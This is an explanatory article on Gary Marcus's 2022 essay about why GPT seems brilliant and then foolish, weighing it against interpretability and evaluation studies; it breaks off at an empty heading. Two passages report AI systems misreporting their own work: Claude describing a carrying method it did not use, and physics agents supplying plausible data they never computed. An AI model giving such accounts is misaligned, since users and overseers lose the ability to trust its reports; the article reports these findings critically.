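# Gary Marcus's 2022 explanation of why GPT seems brilliant one minute and dumb the next

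## The essay and the puzzle it set out to solve

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of large language models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI builds a family of these models called GPT, and on 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which runs on them, to the public. The next day, Marcus published a short essay in his newsletter, *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute*, in which he tried to explain why the same system could produce polished prose and obvious nonsense, sometimes in a single sentence.

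Marcus came to the subject from child psychology. As a doctoral student of Steven Pinker's at MIT, he studied why children say "goed" and "breaked", applying a rule to verbs that don't follow it. His first book, *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), argued that neural networks alone would not account for the human mind, which also manipulates symbols according to rules. He taught at New York University, founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and later started a robotics firm. He therefore knew the technology, but he was hardly neutral, because by 2022 he had been making versions of the same argument about neural networks for more than twenty years.

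ChatGPT was then a free trial. In the post introducing it, OpenAI (2022) asked users to help find its weaknesses and named several. The model sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and it might claim not to know something but answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. Users began testing it at once, and *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes the many tweets in which AI researchers and enthusiasts tried the system's limits. Marcus had seen dozens of failures within 24 hours when a regular reader, Mike Ma, asked him how GPT could seem so brilliant and so stupid at the same time. To illustrate both, Marcus used a fluent passage, sent in by another reader, that recommended churros, the fried pastries, as surgical tools.

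Marcus writes "GPT" or "GPT-3" throughout, but GPT-3 was a model from 2020, and the failures people were sharing that day came from ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported at the launch that ChatGPT belonged to the newer GPT-3.5 series. The distinction matters a little because OpenAI had given ChatGPT further training. People wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies, and the model learned to produce the sort of reply they ranked highly. ChatGPT differed even from InstructGPT, an earlier model with similar training. When OpenAI asked both about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT described a happy visit, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506 and offered to pretend he had come. Marcus's explanation leaves out this extra training. He treats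 the model as the product of text that people wrote for one another, which is a nearly complete description of the original GPT-3 but a less complete one of ChatGPT.

### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. (The pieces are often parts of words, but "word" will do here.) Given the words so far, the network computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The surgeon picked up the" it might give "scalpel" 40 per cent, "phone" 10 and "knife" 8, with tiny shares for tens of thousands of others. The program picks one word by a weighted draw, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

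P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the words which really do come next in the training text get a higher probability. No step in this procedure looks up a fact or checks one. The results can easily make a reader forget that, and Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned in the same month that words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human-like than they are.

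A network has to turn words into numbers before it can calculate with them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or phrase, and words or phrases that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. With lists of only two numbers, "doctor" might be (0.90, 0.10), "physician" (0.88, 0.12) and "banana" (0.05, 0.90). If each list is drawn as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar they are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is almost exactly 1 for "doctor" and "physician" and about 0.17 for "doctor" and "banana". Real models use thousands of numbers for each word and learn them in training.

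The idea has a long history in linguistics. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil (2023) quotes a strong version of it from Christopher Manning of Stanford, who holds that a word's meaning is just a description of where people use it. Whether or not he is right, similarity in use is a poor guide to truth. For example, "won" and "lost" appear in much the same sentences, but swapping one for the other can make a true sentence false.

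### Monkeys and typewriters

Marcus begins with the easy explanation, which is luck. Monkeys striking typewriter keys at random would, given long enough, type *Hamlet*, and perhaps GPT's good answers are accidents of the same kind. The arithmetic is against it. Take a typewriter with 27 keys, for the letters and the space, and one given sentence of 40 characters. The monkey has a 1 in 27 chance of hitting each correct key, so it types the sentence about once in 27⁴⁰ tries, or roughly 10⁵⁷. A million monkeys making a million attempts a second each would need more than 10³⁷ years. (Marcus speaks of billions of years, which is far too kind to the monkeys.)

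GPT only has to produce a good sentence, not a particular one, so it may be fairer to count any string that passes as English. Suppose 10²⁴ different strings of 40 characters would pass. The monkeys would then succeed about once in 10³³ tries, while GPT still succeeds almost every time, with nobody sorting the output beforehand. Even if the monkeys typed whole words, they would produce what Marcus calls word salad, which GPT rarely produces.

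Marcus grants that chance plays a part, because the model picks each word by a weighted random draw. This is one reason the same prompt can produce two different answers. But the weights very strongly favour fluent text. For a 200-word answer to come out fluent 98 times in 100, the model must put about 99.99 per cent of its probability, at every step, on words that keep the text fluent (0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98). An explanation has to show how the model came to favour fluent text so strongly, and why it favours true statements so much less reliably. A simple check, which Marcus does not mention, is to switch off the draw and always take the most probable word. The model then gives practically the same answer to a given prompt every time, and some of its answers are still wrong.

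### Bender's parrot

Marcus directs this argument at Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. He includes an image of one of her posts, says it suggests "something similar" to the monkey comparison, and replies that what really happens is "more subtle than Bender lets on". That may be a fair reply to the post, but Bender's published position is quite different from the monkey comparison.

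Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Statistics about how the forms combine guide the stitching, and meaning plays no part. They call the model "stochastic" because probabilities govern its output, and a "parrot" because it repeats what it does not understand. When Tech Brew (2021) interviewed Bender about the paper, she also traced the output to patterns in the training data. The figure of 10⁵⁷ does not count against her view, because the parrot, unlike a monkey at a typewriter, has learned from a good part of the internet.

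Her main interest, though, is in why people find the output meaningful. Her explanation is that people understand one another by working out what a speaker believes and intends, and they do the same with any text in a language they know, whatever produced it. On this account, readers supply the coherence they see in machine text. Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the underlying point in 2020 with a fable, which Weil retells. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of their messages without ever seeing the islands, and begins to impersonate one of them. The impersonation works until the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

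Marcus denies that GPT-3 has any grasp of the world, and he says Bender would agree. Neither would trust it for facts. In a post about ChatGPT and Galactica, Meta's model for scientific text, Bender called language models unfit for "accessing" knowledge. But while Bender explains why fluent, sensible-looking passages impress us, Marcus wants to know why they come out plausible so reliably, and he looks for the answer in the people who wrote the training text.

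The two accounts are compatible, but they explain different things. Readers are generous to good and bad answers alike, so their generosity cannot explain why one answer is right and the next is wrong. Bender could say that the statistics of the training text explain the difference, and she would probably be correct. Marcus's essay is largely his attempt to explain how they do.

### The answer in two parts, and where it came from

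Marcus calls GPT "the king of pastiche", a mimic that imitates what others have written. Roughly, he attributes its blunders to how it works and its brilliance to the people whose writing it draws on, though substitution plays a part in both. GPT sometimes loses track of what he calls bindings, the ties in its training text between things and their properties, such as a country and its number of wins. Embeddings make it good at substituting synonyms and related phrases, but these substitutions also lead to errors. It also never fully masters rules that hold for every case. But people wrote the sentences it draws on, mostly about real things, so each piece it paraphrases originally made sense. The pieces it joins usually have some feature in common, though often an irrelevant one.

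Much of this was familiar to his readers. In January 2020 Marcus had published a critique of GPT-2, whose knowledge he later summed up as "spotty and pointillistic". That August, he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and frequent co-author, made the same criticism of GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. One of their tests described a thirsty person with a bad cold who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis explained that phrases like this often follow such a build-up in stories, and that the model was cutting and pasting on a massive scale. They used the verb "stitching" some months before the parrot paper did.

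Marcus and Davis also reported that when they recast the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose the safe one. An optimist could conclude that the model had the knowledge and the original wording had confused it. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. That is a fair complaint about a tool, but it does not settle whether the model had the knowledge. Their evidence was also thin, as they admitted. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran a small number of examples for them. A handful of prompts designed by a system's critics can prove that it fails in certain ways, but not how often.

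By December 2022 the complaint about access no longer applied. On the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Hanna and Bender later discussed why ChatGPT caused so much more excitement than GPT-3. Bender, who had seen ChatGPT as "more of the same", attributed the excitement partly to the fact that everybody could now try it. Marcus's position had also changed in one respect. In 2020 he and Davis called incoherence GPT-3's "constant companion" and quoted a story about lemonade that drifted into the founding of a cremation association. In 2022 he granted that almost everything GPT produced was fluent and at least vaguely plausible. He therefore had to explain GPT's successes, and the essay adds that explanation to the earlier pieces.

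It also answers, in part, a complaint about his method. Earlier in 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, had described a cycle in which a new model impresses people, somebody (usually Marcus) shows it failing at trivial tasks, a bigger model masters those tasks, and the critics find harder ones. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus cheerfully admitted to having a shtick and added that Davis shared it. A list of failures does go out of date as Alexander describes, but an explanation of the failures is easier to refute because one can test it on the successes too.

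### Early reception

The essay was among the earliest responses to ChatGPT. *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, lists about fifteen pieces of coverage from the first two weeks of December, roughly in date order, and Marcus's essay comes first. Several other titles pose the same puzzle, including one that calls ChatGPT "amazing, creative, and totally wrong". In one example from the post, ChatGPT recommended dark blue paint for the Royal Marines of the Napoleonic wars, who wore red. But the post also notes that ChatGPT did much better than GPT-3 wherever the writer had compared them, and shows it answering correctly that ducks lay eggs and lions do not. In the comments, one reader was surprised to hear that such a system had no internal model of what its sentences meant. The linguist Mark Liberman replied that it had no explicit one, only patterns of words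 occurring together, though neither of them had looked inside the network to check.

On 4 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." He was jokingly accepting the description while denying that it is an insult. If people also string words together by probability, then mimicry is not a flaw in a machine, and that would undercut Marcus's criticism of GPT as pastiche as much as Bender's criticism of it as a parrot. Bender objected, telling Weil that people so want the models to be intelligent that they are "willing to take themselves as a point of reference and devalue that". Marcus had already published a different reply. He argued that GPT's sentences get whatever sense they have from the people whose sentences it recombines, who were mostly talking about things in the world.

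## Recombining what people wrote, without understanding it

People recombine too. Almost every new sentence reuses old words and phrases, so pastiche is a fault only if the writer joins the pieces badly. Marcus's example of a bad join is the churro passage, which recommends churros to surgeons because their compact size "allows for greater precision and control during surgery". He notes that GPT neither found this claim on the web nor worked it out from what churros and operations are like.

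### How a pastry becomes a surgical tool

In Marcus's account, GPT's sentence about churros and surgery began with someone who knew about surgery and wrote, truthfully, that a small instrument gives the surgeon more control. GPT had also come to group churros with other small things, which Marcus suggests include baseballs, grasshoppers and forceps. When it has to write about churros and surgery, it takes a claim that is true of one small object, paraphrases it and applies it to another. Marcus compares this to cut and paste with a thesaurus in the middle.

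An invented case shows how size alone could carry the claim across. Give each object a 1 for every property it has and a 0 for every property it lacks:

| | Small | Rigid | Sterile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forceps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Churro | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To find the cosine of two lists, multiply them item by item, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both lists. For the churro and the forceps this gives 1 / (√1 × √3), or about 0.58. The bus, which has only rigidity in common with the forceps, gets the same score. But the sentence is about compact size, so let size count double. The lists are now (2, 1, 1) for the forceps, (2, 0, 0) for the churro and (0, 1, 0) for the bus:

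churro and forceps: 4 / (2 × √6) ≈ 0.82

bus and forceps: 1 / (1 × √6) ≈ 0.41

A program that copied claims between any two objects with a similarity above 0.7 would now attach the surgical claim to the churro but not to the bus. The churro's similarity of 0.82 comes entirely from its size, because its other numbers are 0. A program with a rule that surgical tools must be rigid and sterile would reject both objects.

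Real embeddings have no columns labelled "small" or "sterile", and Marcus did not measure where GPT places churros. He hedges the grouping with "roughly speaking" and "presumably", and it may well be wrong, because people write about churros in much the same way as doughnuts, so "churro" should be much closer to "doughnut" than to "forceps".

The other half of Marcus's explanation is that GPT's output makes sense because people wrote the text it draws on. This depends on grounding, the connection between words and the real things they are about. Many of those people had handled instruments or eaten churros, so what they wrote still sounds sensible when GPT reuses it. If Marcus is right, mistakes should appear mostly where GPT joins pieces of text. He does not test this prediction, though it is testable. He acknowledges that people's statements are only "generally" grounded. People also write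 jokes, advertisements and falsehoods, which a model can repeat without recombining anything.

### What happened when readers asked

The churro passage was a poor example, because anyone following its prompt would have written nonsense. In the comments under Marcus's essay, readers objected that GPT had done as it was told. One quoted the prompt, which said that scientists had found churros to be the perfect tools for home surgery and asked for an article with scientific citations.

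The same reader got a similar article from ChatGPT and then asked whether it was fiction. ChatGPT answered that the article was satirical and that its citations were not real. When the reader asked how plausible the claims were, it replied that churros are not sterile and could cause infection. Another reader asked directly whether a churro would work as a surgical tool and was told no, partly because churros are not sharp enough.

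Marcus had written that GPT has no idea which small things really help a surgeon. These answers contradict him, though only about ChatGPT and churros. A patch seems unlikely to explain them, because the original prompt still produced the absurd article on the day of the follow-up questions, eight days after the essay. However, an unsigned comment in the thread says that "they" often patch failures which the commenter has made public.

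The claim of pastiche can stand without its example, because the sensible answers may be pastiche too. The web is full of warnings about unsterile objects, and a model could attach one of those to churros as easily as it attached the praise. ChatGPT's further objection that churros lack the "heat conductivity" necessary for surgery is some evidence of this, since few surgeons would consider that a main problem.

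ChatGPT correctly told a third reader that a plain ball would land before a ball with a parachute, but it gave 2 as the radius of a circle drawn around a square with sides of 1. (The radius is half the square's diagonal of √2, or about 0.71.) The reader suspected that ChatGPT had some model of real objects, but a shaky one. Individual answers will not settle whether it does, because Marcus could reply that falling balls and parachutes are common in textbooks.

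### Whether people have world models

A world model is an internal representation of things and how they behave that a system can use to work out what would happen. Marcus infers from GPT's mistakes that it has none. Scott Alexander challenged that inference in June 2022, six months before the essay, by asking a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT. The child got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. Alexander asked what such mistakes prove about the child if they prove that GPT has no world model.

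Alexander thinks that human world models are patchy too. He cites dreams, adults who are not concentrating, and interviews that the Soviet psychologist Luria held with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk of what he had not seen. Alexander concludes from cases like these that the brain starts with pattern-matching, and that in favourable conditions some of the patterns come to work like logic. He thinks the same might happen in a large enough network. He puts the chance at "close to 50-50" and complains that Marcus seems to have ruled it out.

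One child is a very small sample, and similar scores do not show similar methods. The peasant arguably helps Marcus's side, because he declined to make a claim about bears he knew nothing about, which people would like language models to do more often.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls it odd to test reasoning models on problems that most people could not reason through flawlessly either. Marcus, however, writes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that he has no interest in a general intelligence that can't do arithmetic, and that he hopes for machines that combine the causal reasoning of the best scientists with the power of computers. That is a sensible demand to make of a tool, but a system could fall well short of it and still have a world model, as most people do.

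The phrase "just a pattern matcher" is confusing in a similar way. Language models do detect patterns in their input, and those patterns shape what they write. But people who use the phrase usually mean that the model has memorised the surface of its training text and can't go beyond it. That doesn't follow from how the model learned. Training strengthens whatever internal process predicts the next word well, and knowing how things behave is a good way to predict what people will write about them. Natural selection similarly favoured only survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who can play chess. Researchers have to look inside a given network to find out what it has learned.

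### A network that keeps track of a board

A few weeks before Marcus wrote his essay, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small relative of GPT on 20 million games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. Each game in the training data was just a list of the squares played, and nobody gave the network the rules or any hint that there was a board. In new games, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers retrained it without any games that began on a particular one of the four possible opening squares. The error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent.

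They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to identify the contents of each square from the first network's internal numbers. The probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with about 26 per cent when the first network was untrained. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the team also changed the internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the changed board. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, counting illegal moves it proposed and legal moves it missed. The average would have been 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The network did just as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. Pastiche explains that result poorly, because no game in the training data could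 have passed through such a board.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. But Othello is easy to model because the list of moves determines what is on every square, whereas text about surgery leaves out most of what a surgeon knows.

### Tracing the steps inside Claude

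For ordinary language, some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes what happens inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when somebody asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Internal features that stand for Texas become active, and together with features for "capital" they lead to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is recombination, but the model joined two facts that belong together, and by the right link. That is a counterexample to the claim at the end of Marcus's essay that it still takes a human to know which pieces belong together.

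The researchers chose examples on which their method worked. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind Anthropic's summary, reports that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. The researchers also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route to Austin. Their work therefore shows that a language model can reason in steps, but not how often it does.

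Another of Anthropic's examples supports Marcus's view better. To add 36 and 59, Claude runs two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the total and one for its last digit, and then combines them. But if a user asks how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without such help. The explanation is a clear case of pastiche, and it misdescribes how Claude reached the correct sum.

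### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict very well without having learned why things happen. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained one on the simulated paths of planets in 10 million solar systems. In new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit the facts, and 1 is a perfect fit.) If the network had worked out Newton's law of gravity on the way, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to predict the force F between a planet and its sun, which follows from their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them:

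F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Its force predictions were poor. The researchers then ran a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers, and for five different samples of solar systems it came up with five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the distance does not appear at all. From a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law all five times.

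The team ran a smaller test on three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models a planet's path and the true force at 10 of its 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training text.

They also retested Othello. Networks that they trained further to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seemed to have kept only as much of the board as the next move required. But learning to predict moves did help with other questions. After further training to tell which colour had more discs, a network of GPT's type was right 96 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for one that had never learned to predict moves.

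Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure with gravity to how Vafa's team set up the problem. That team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as any two words. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With only the last two, its internal numbers encoded the gravitational force almost exactly (R² about 0.999). With the last 100, they encoded the shape of the ellipse instead, and the predictions were better.

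The second network did have a model of orbits, as Kepler did when he described them as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, but its model would be useless for a falling apple. Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving every sun the same mass. They looked for the force inside the network but did not repeat the test of applying it to new tasks. Their result still suggests that training on prediction can produce a physical law, but not reliably when a cruder description predicts just as well.

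### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Two members of Vafa's team also worked on *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which comes closer to Marcus's complaint. The paper argues that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways, so somebody who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can pass the exam without having the concept. The paper calls this "potemkin" understanding, after the villages with nothing behind their façades.

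The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. But with concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the tasks in each of two categories, writing new examples and editing existing ones. When recognising examples, they answered wrongly roughly 28 per cent of the time, a failure score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

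This is better evidence for Marcus than the churros, because nobody had asked for nonsense. A model could assemble a good definition from textbooks, but a new example has to fit the definition. However, the study has no human score for comparison. Its authors give examples of mistakes they believe nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme is convincing. Others are less clear-cut. Some questions asked whether Reddit posts showed a given psychological bias, and plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with an expert about whether a post shows it.

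Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce examples and then, in a separate query, judge them. GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random. Two models trained in step-by-step reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored only 0.03 and 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed about half of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent and still make mistakes.

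Reasoning also helped in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what a character in a story believes after small changes to the plot. Newer models handled the changes better than GPT-3 had, and Claude did better with its reasoning switched on. Two of the changes remained difficult, and the paper hypothesizes that they are trivial only for someone who can picture the scene. That would fit Marcus's view that the models don't grasp the things described.

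In March 2026, AI systems could still explain a method better than they could carry it out. *PRBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of physics papers from start to finish. The agents often showed a strong understanding of the method and wrote complete programs, but their numerical results were wrong, and in some cases an agent supplied plausible data that it had never computed. ChatGPT had also made up the citations in its churro article, but that prompt had asked for an absurd article, while the agents had been asked to reproduce real results.

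## Keeping track of which property belongs to what, and following general rules

Marcus says that GPT sometimes loses track of bindings, or which property belongs to what, and that it never fully masters general rules, which have to hold even for cases that weren't in its training data. These two claims are more technical than his claim that GPT produces pastiche, and much easier to test.

### England's five wins

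Marcus takes his example of a binding from the Eurovision Song Contest. The training text joins "England" to "won 5 Eurovision contests", and over the course of training GPT may lose the exact link between the two. (The example contains a slip of its own, because the five wins belong to the United Kingdom and England does not enter separately.)

Marcus doesn't explain how the link gets lost, but the way models learn suggests an answer. A language model keeps everything it learns in one shared set of internal numbers, rather than in a separate row for each country as a database would, and every sentence in training adjusts those numbers slightly. Sentences about the United Kingdom's five wins look much like sentences about Ireland's seven, and the two countries probably have similar embeddings. Training that makes "five" more probable after the United Kingdom therefore tends to make it a little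 more probable after Ireland too. Thousands of sentences about each country would correct the mistake, but a handful might not.

The essay does not distinguish facts a model stored during training from pairings a user states in the prompt. If the prompt gives the number of wins for each country, the model only has to keep track of which number goes with which country, without retrieving the numbers from its training. Researchers have studied the two cases separately, with rather different results.

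### Pairings in the prompt

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages that put Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, without naming either city, and asked where Bob lives. Any model can learn from its training text that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt connects Bob with Thailand. The researchers found that LLaMA-30b, a model from Meta, marks both members of a pair with matching tags, which they call binding IDs. Each tag is a list of numbers that the model adds to its internal numbers for the word:

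"Bob" + tag for pair 2

"Thailand" + tag for pair 2

To answer the question, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping only the two countries' tags. The model then put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. When they swapped the people's tags as well, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random numbers of the same size had no effect. The tags also carried over between tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, tags from a task about fruit gave 80 per cent accuracy on the capitals, compared with 88 per cent for the capitals task's own tags and 33 per cent for guessing.

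These lists had only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The prevailing view was that a model finds its answer by position. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie, it would locate pie in the second clause and take the name from there. To test this, the researchers copied values the model had computed for one prompt into its processing of another, choosing the prompts so that position pointed to one answer and other possible clues pointed to different ones.

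Position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring groups. The models make up for this by using the word "pie" to find the name that goes with it, or by following an internal pointer that leads straight to "Ann". A formula that combined all three methods matched one model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

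The blur between neighbouring groups closely resembles what Marcus described, except that it arises while the model reads the prompt, and it grows with the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups (a token is a word or part of one), information about position almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this may be why models tend to overlook material in the middle of long prompts. In short prompts, though, even models from early 2023 matched the pairs correctly.

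### Facts that work in one direction

GPT-3 can learn a fact in one order and fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the model further training on 30 invented facts that put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 wordings. When given a name, the model produced the exact description half the time. When given a description, it never produced the right name, and the right name was no more probable than a random one from the list. After training on facts that put the description first, the model named the person 96.7 per cent of the time but could describe the person only 0.1 per cent of the time.

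GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For instance, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son as Tom Cruise. This second test is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and the model may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

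"Loses track" describes this failure poorly. If training had left only a weak link between Daphne Barrington and the film, the model should have been unreliable in both directions, but it was fairly good in one and hopeless in the other. It had not applied a general rule, that if A is B then B is A, to what it learned in training. Yet GPT-4 could apply the rule to what it was reading, and had no trouble reversing "A is B" when Berglund and colleagues put that statement in the prompt.

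The direction of training seems to cause much of the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama, trained to predict the next word, scored 0. Further training with a modified method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names in their normal order, and got far better results on reversal tasks. They also explain that more data alone does not solve the problem because most facts are rare, so even the whole internet will contain many of them in only one order.

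### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

A missing fact does little harm if the model answers "I don't know." Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that Google's Gemma 2 models have one internal signal for names they can recall facts about and another for names they cannot. The first responds to "Michael Jordan" and the second to "Michael Joordan". The same two signals work for basketball players, films, songs and cities.

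These signals also affect what the model does. The researchers asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unfamiliar names. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, the model declined to answer almost every time. Strengthening the "known" signal made it refuse slightly less often, and it invented details about a nonexistent basketball player.

Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. By default, Claude answers that it lacks the information, but recognising a familiar name switches this default off. Claude declines to answer when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it answered that he plays chess. Claude can also give a false answer without this intervention if it recognises a name but has little other information about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher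 Andrej Karpathy, for example, it named a famous one that he did not help write.

Marcus's account of lost bindings explains why the model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one so confidently. That can happen in these cases because one process recognises the name and another recalls the facts, and the first can succeed when the second fails. This explanation is incomplete. Anthropic's researchers had to push the signals far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse to say which sport Michael Jordan plays.

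### A rule for every country

Marcus's example of a general rule also concerns a contest between countries. Tidied up slightly, it reads:

For all countries A and B, if wins(A) > wins(B), then A is a better candidate than B for "country with the most wins".

By 2022 Ireland had won Eurovision seven times and the United Kingdom five. If A is Ireland and B is the United Kingdom, A has more wins than B, so Ireland is the better candidate for the country with the most wins. Showing that no country has won more often would require comparing Ireland with every other country in the same way.

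In the rule, A and B are variables, placeholders that anything of the right kind can fill, so the rule works just as well for an invented country. If a prompt gives Ruritania nine wins, Ruritania beats Ireland. A system that had only learned that "Ireland" and "most wins" often occur together would still answer "Ireland".

According to Marcus, the central claim of *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) was that standard neural networks have trouble with general rules. In his Communications of the ACM article, he traces the argument to 1998, when he showed that simple networks handled cases like those in their training but failed on others. A year later he reported that seven-month-old infants who heard nonsense syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga" could tell whether entirely new syllables followed the same pattern, which the standard networks of the time could not do.

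His phrase "never fully masters" is ambiguous. It could mean that a model has no process that works for every case, only a memory of similar cases. It could also mean that the model has such a process but sometimes makes mistakes in carrying it out, like a pupil who knows how to add but forgets to carry the 1 in one sum out of twenty. Wrong answers are consistent with both readings, but only the first would support the book.

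The tags that Feng and Steinhardt found are evidence that models can represent something like a variable. A tag marks "the second pair" whatever the pair contains, and it still works in a different task. The pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found resemble another programming device, a stored address that leads to data. In one test, they copied internal numbers from a prompt whose answer was "cod" into a prompt that did not mention cod. When they did this at one layer, the model did not answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to. When they did it one layer later, after the model had followed the pointer and retrieved the word, the model answered "cod".

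Marcus could accept all this. In his book, he argued that a mind needs symbols, but he did not deny that a neural network might come to implement them. The essay's claim, however, is about what GPT can do, and a model with tags and pointers has at least some of the mechanisms needed to follow general rules.

### Multiplying and adding

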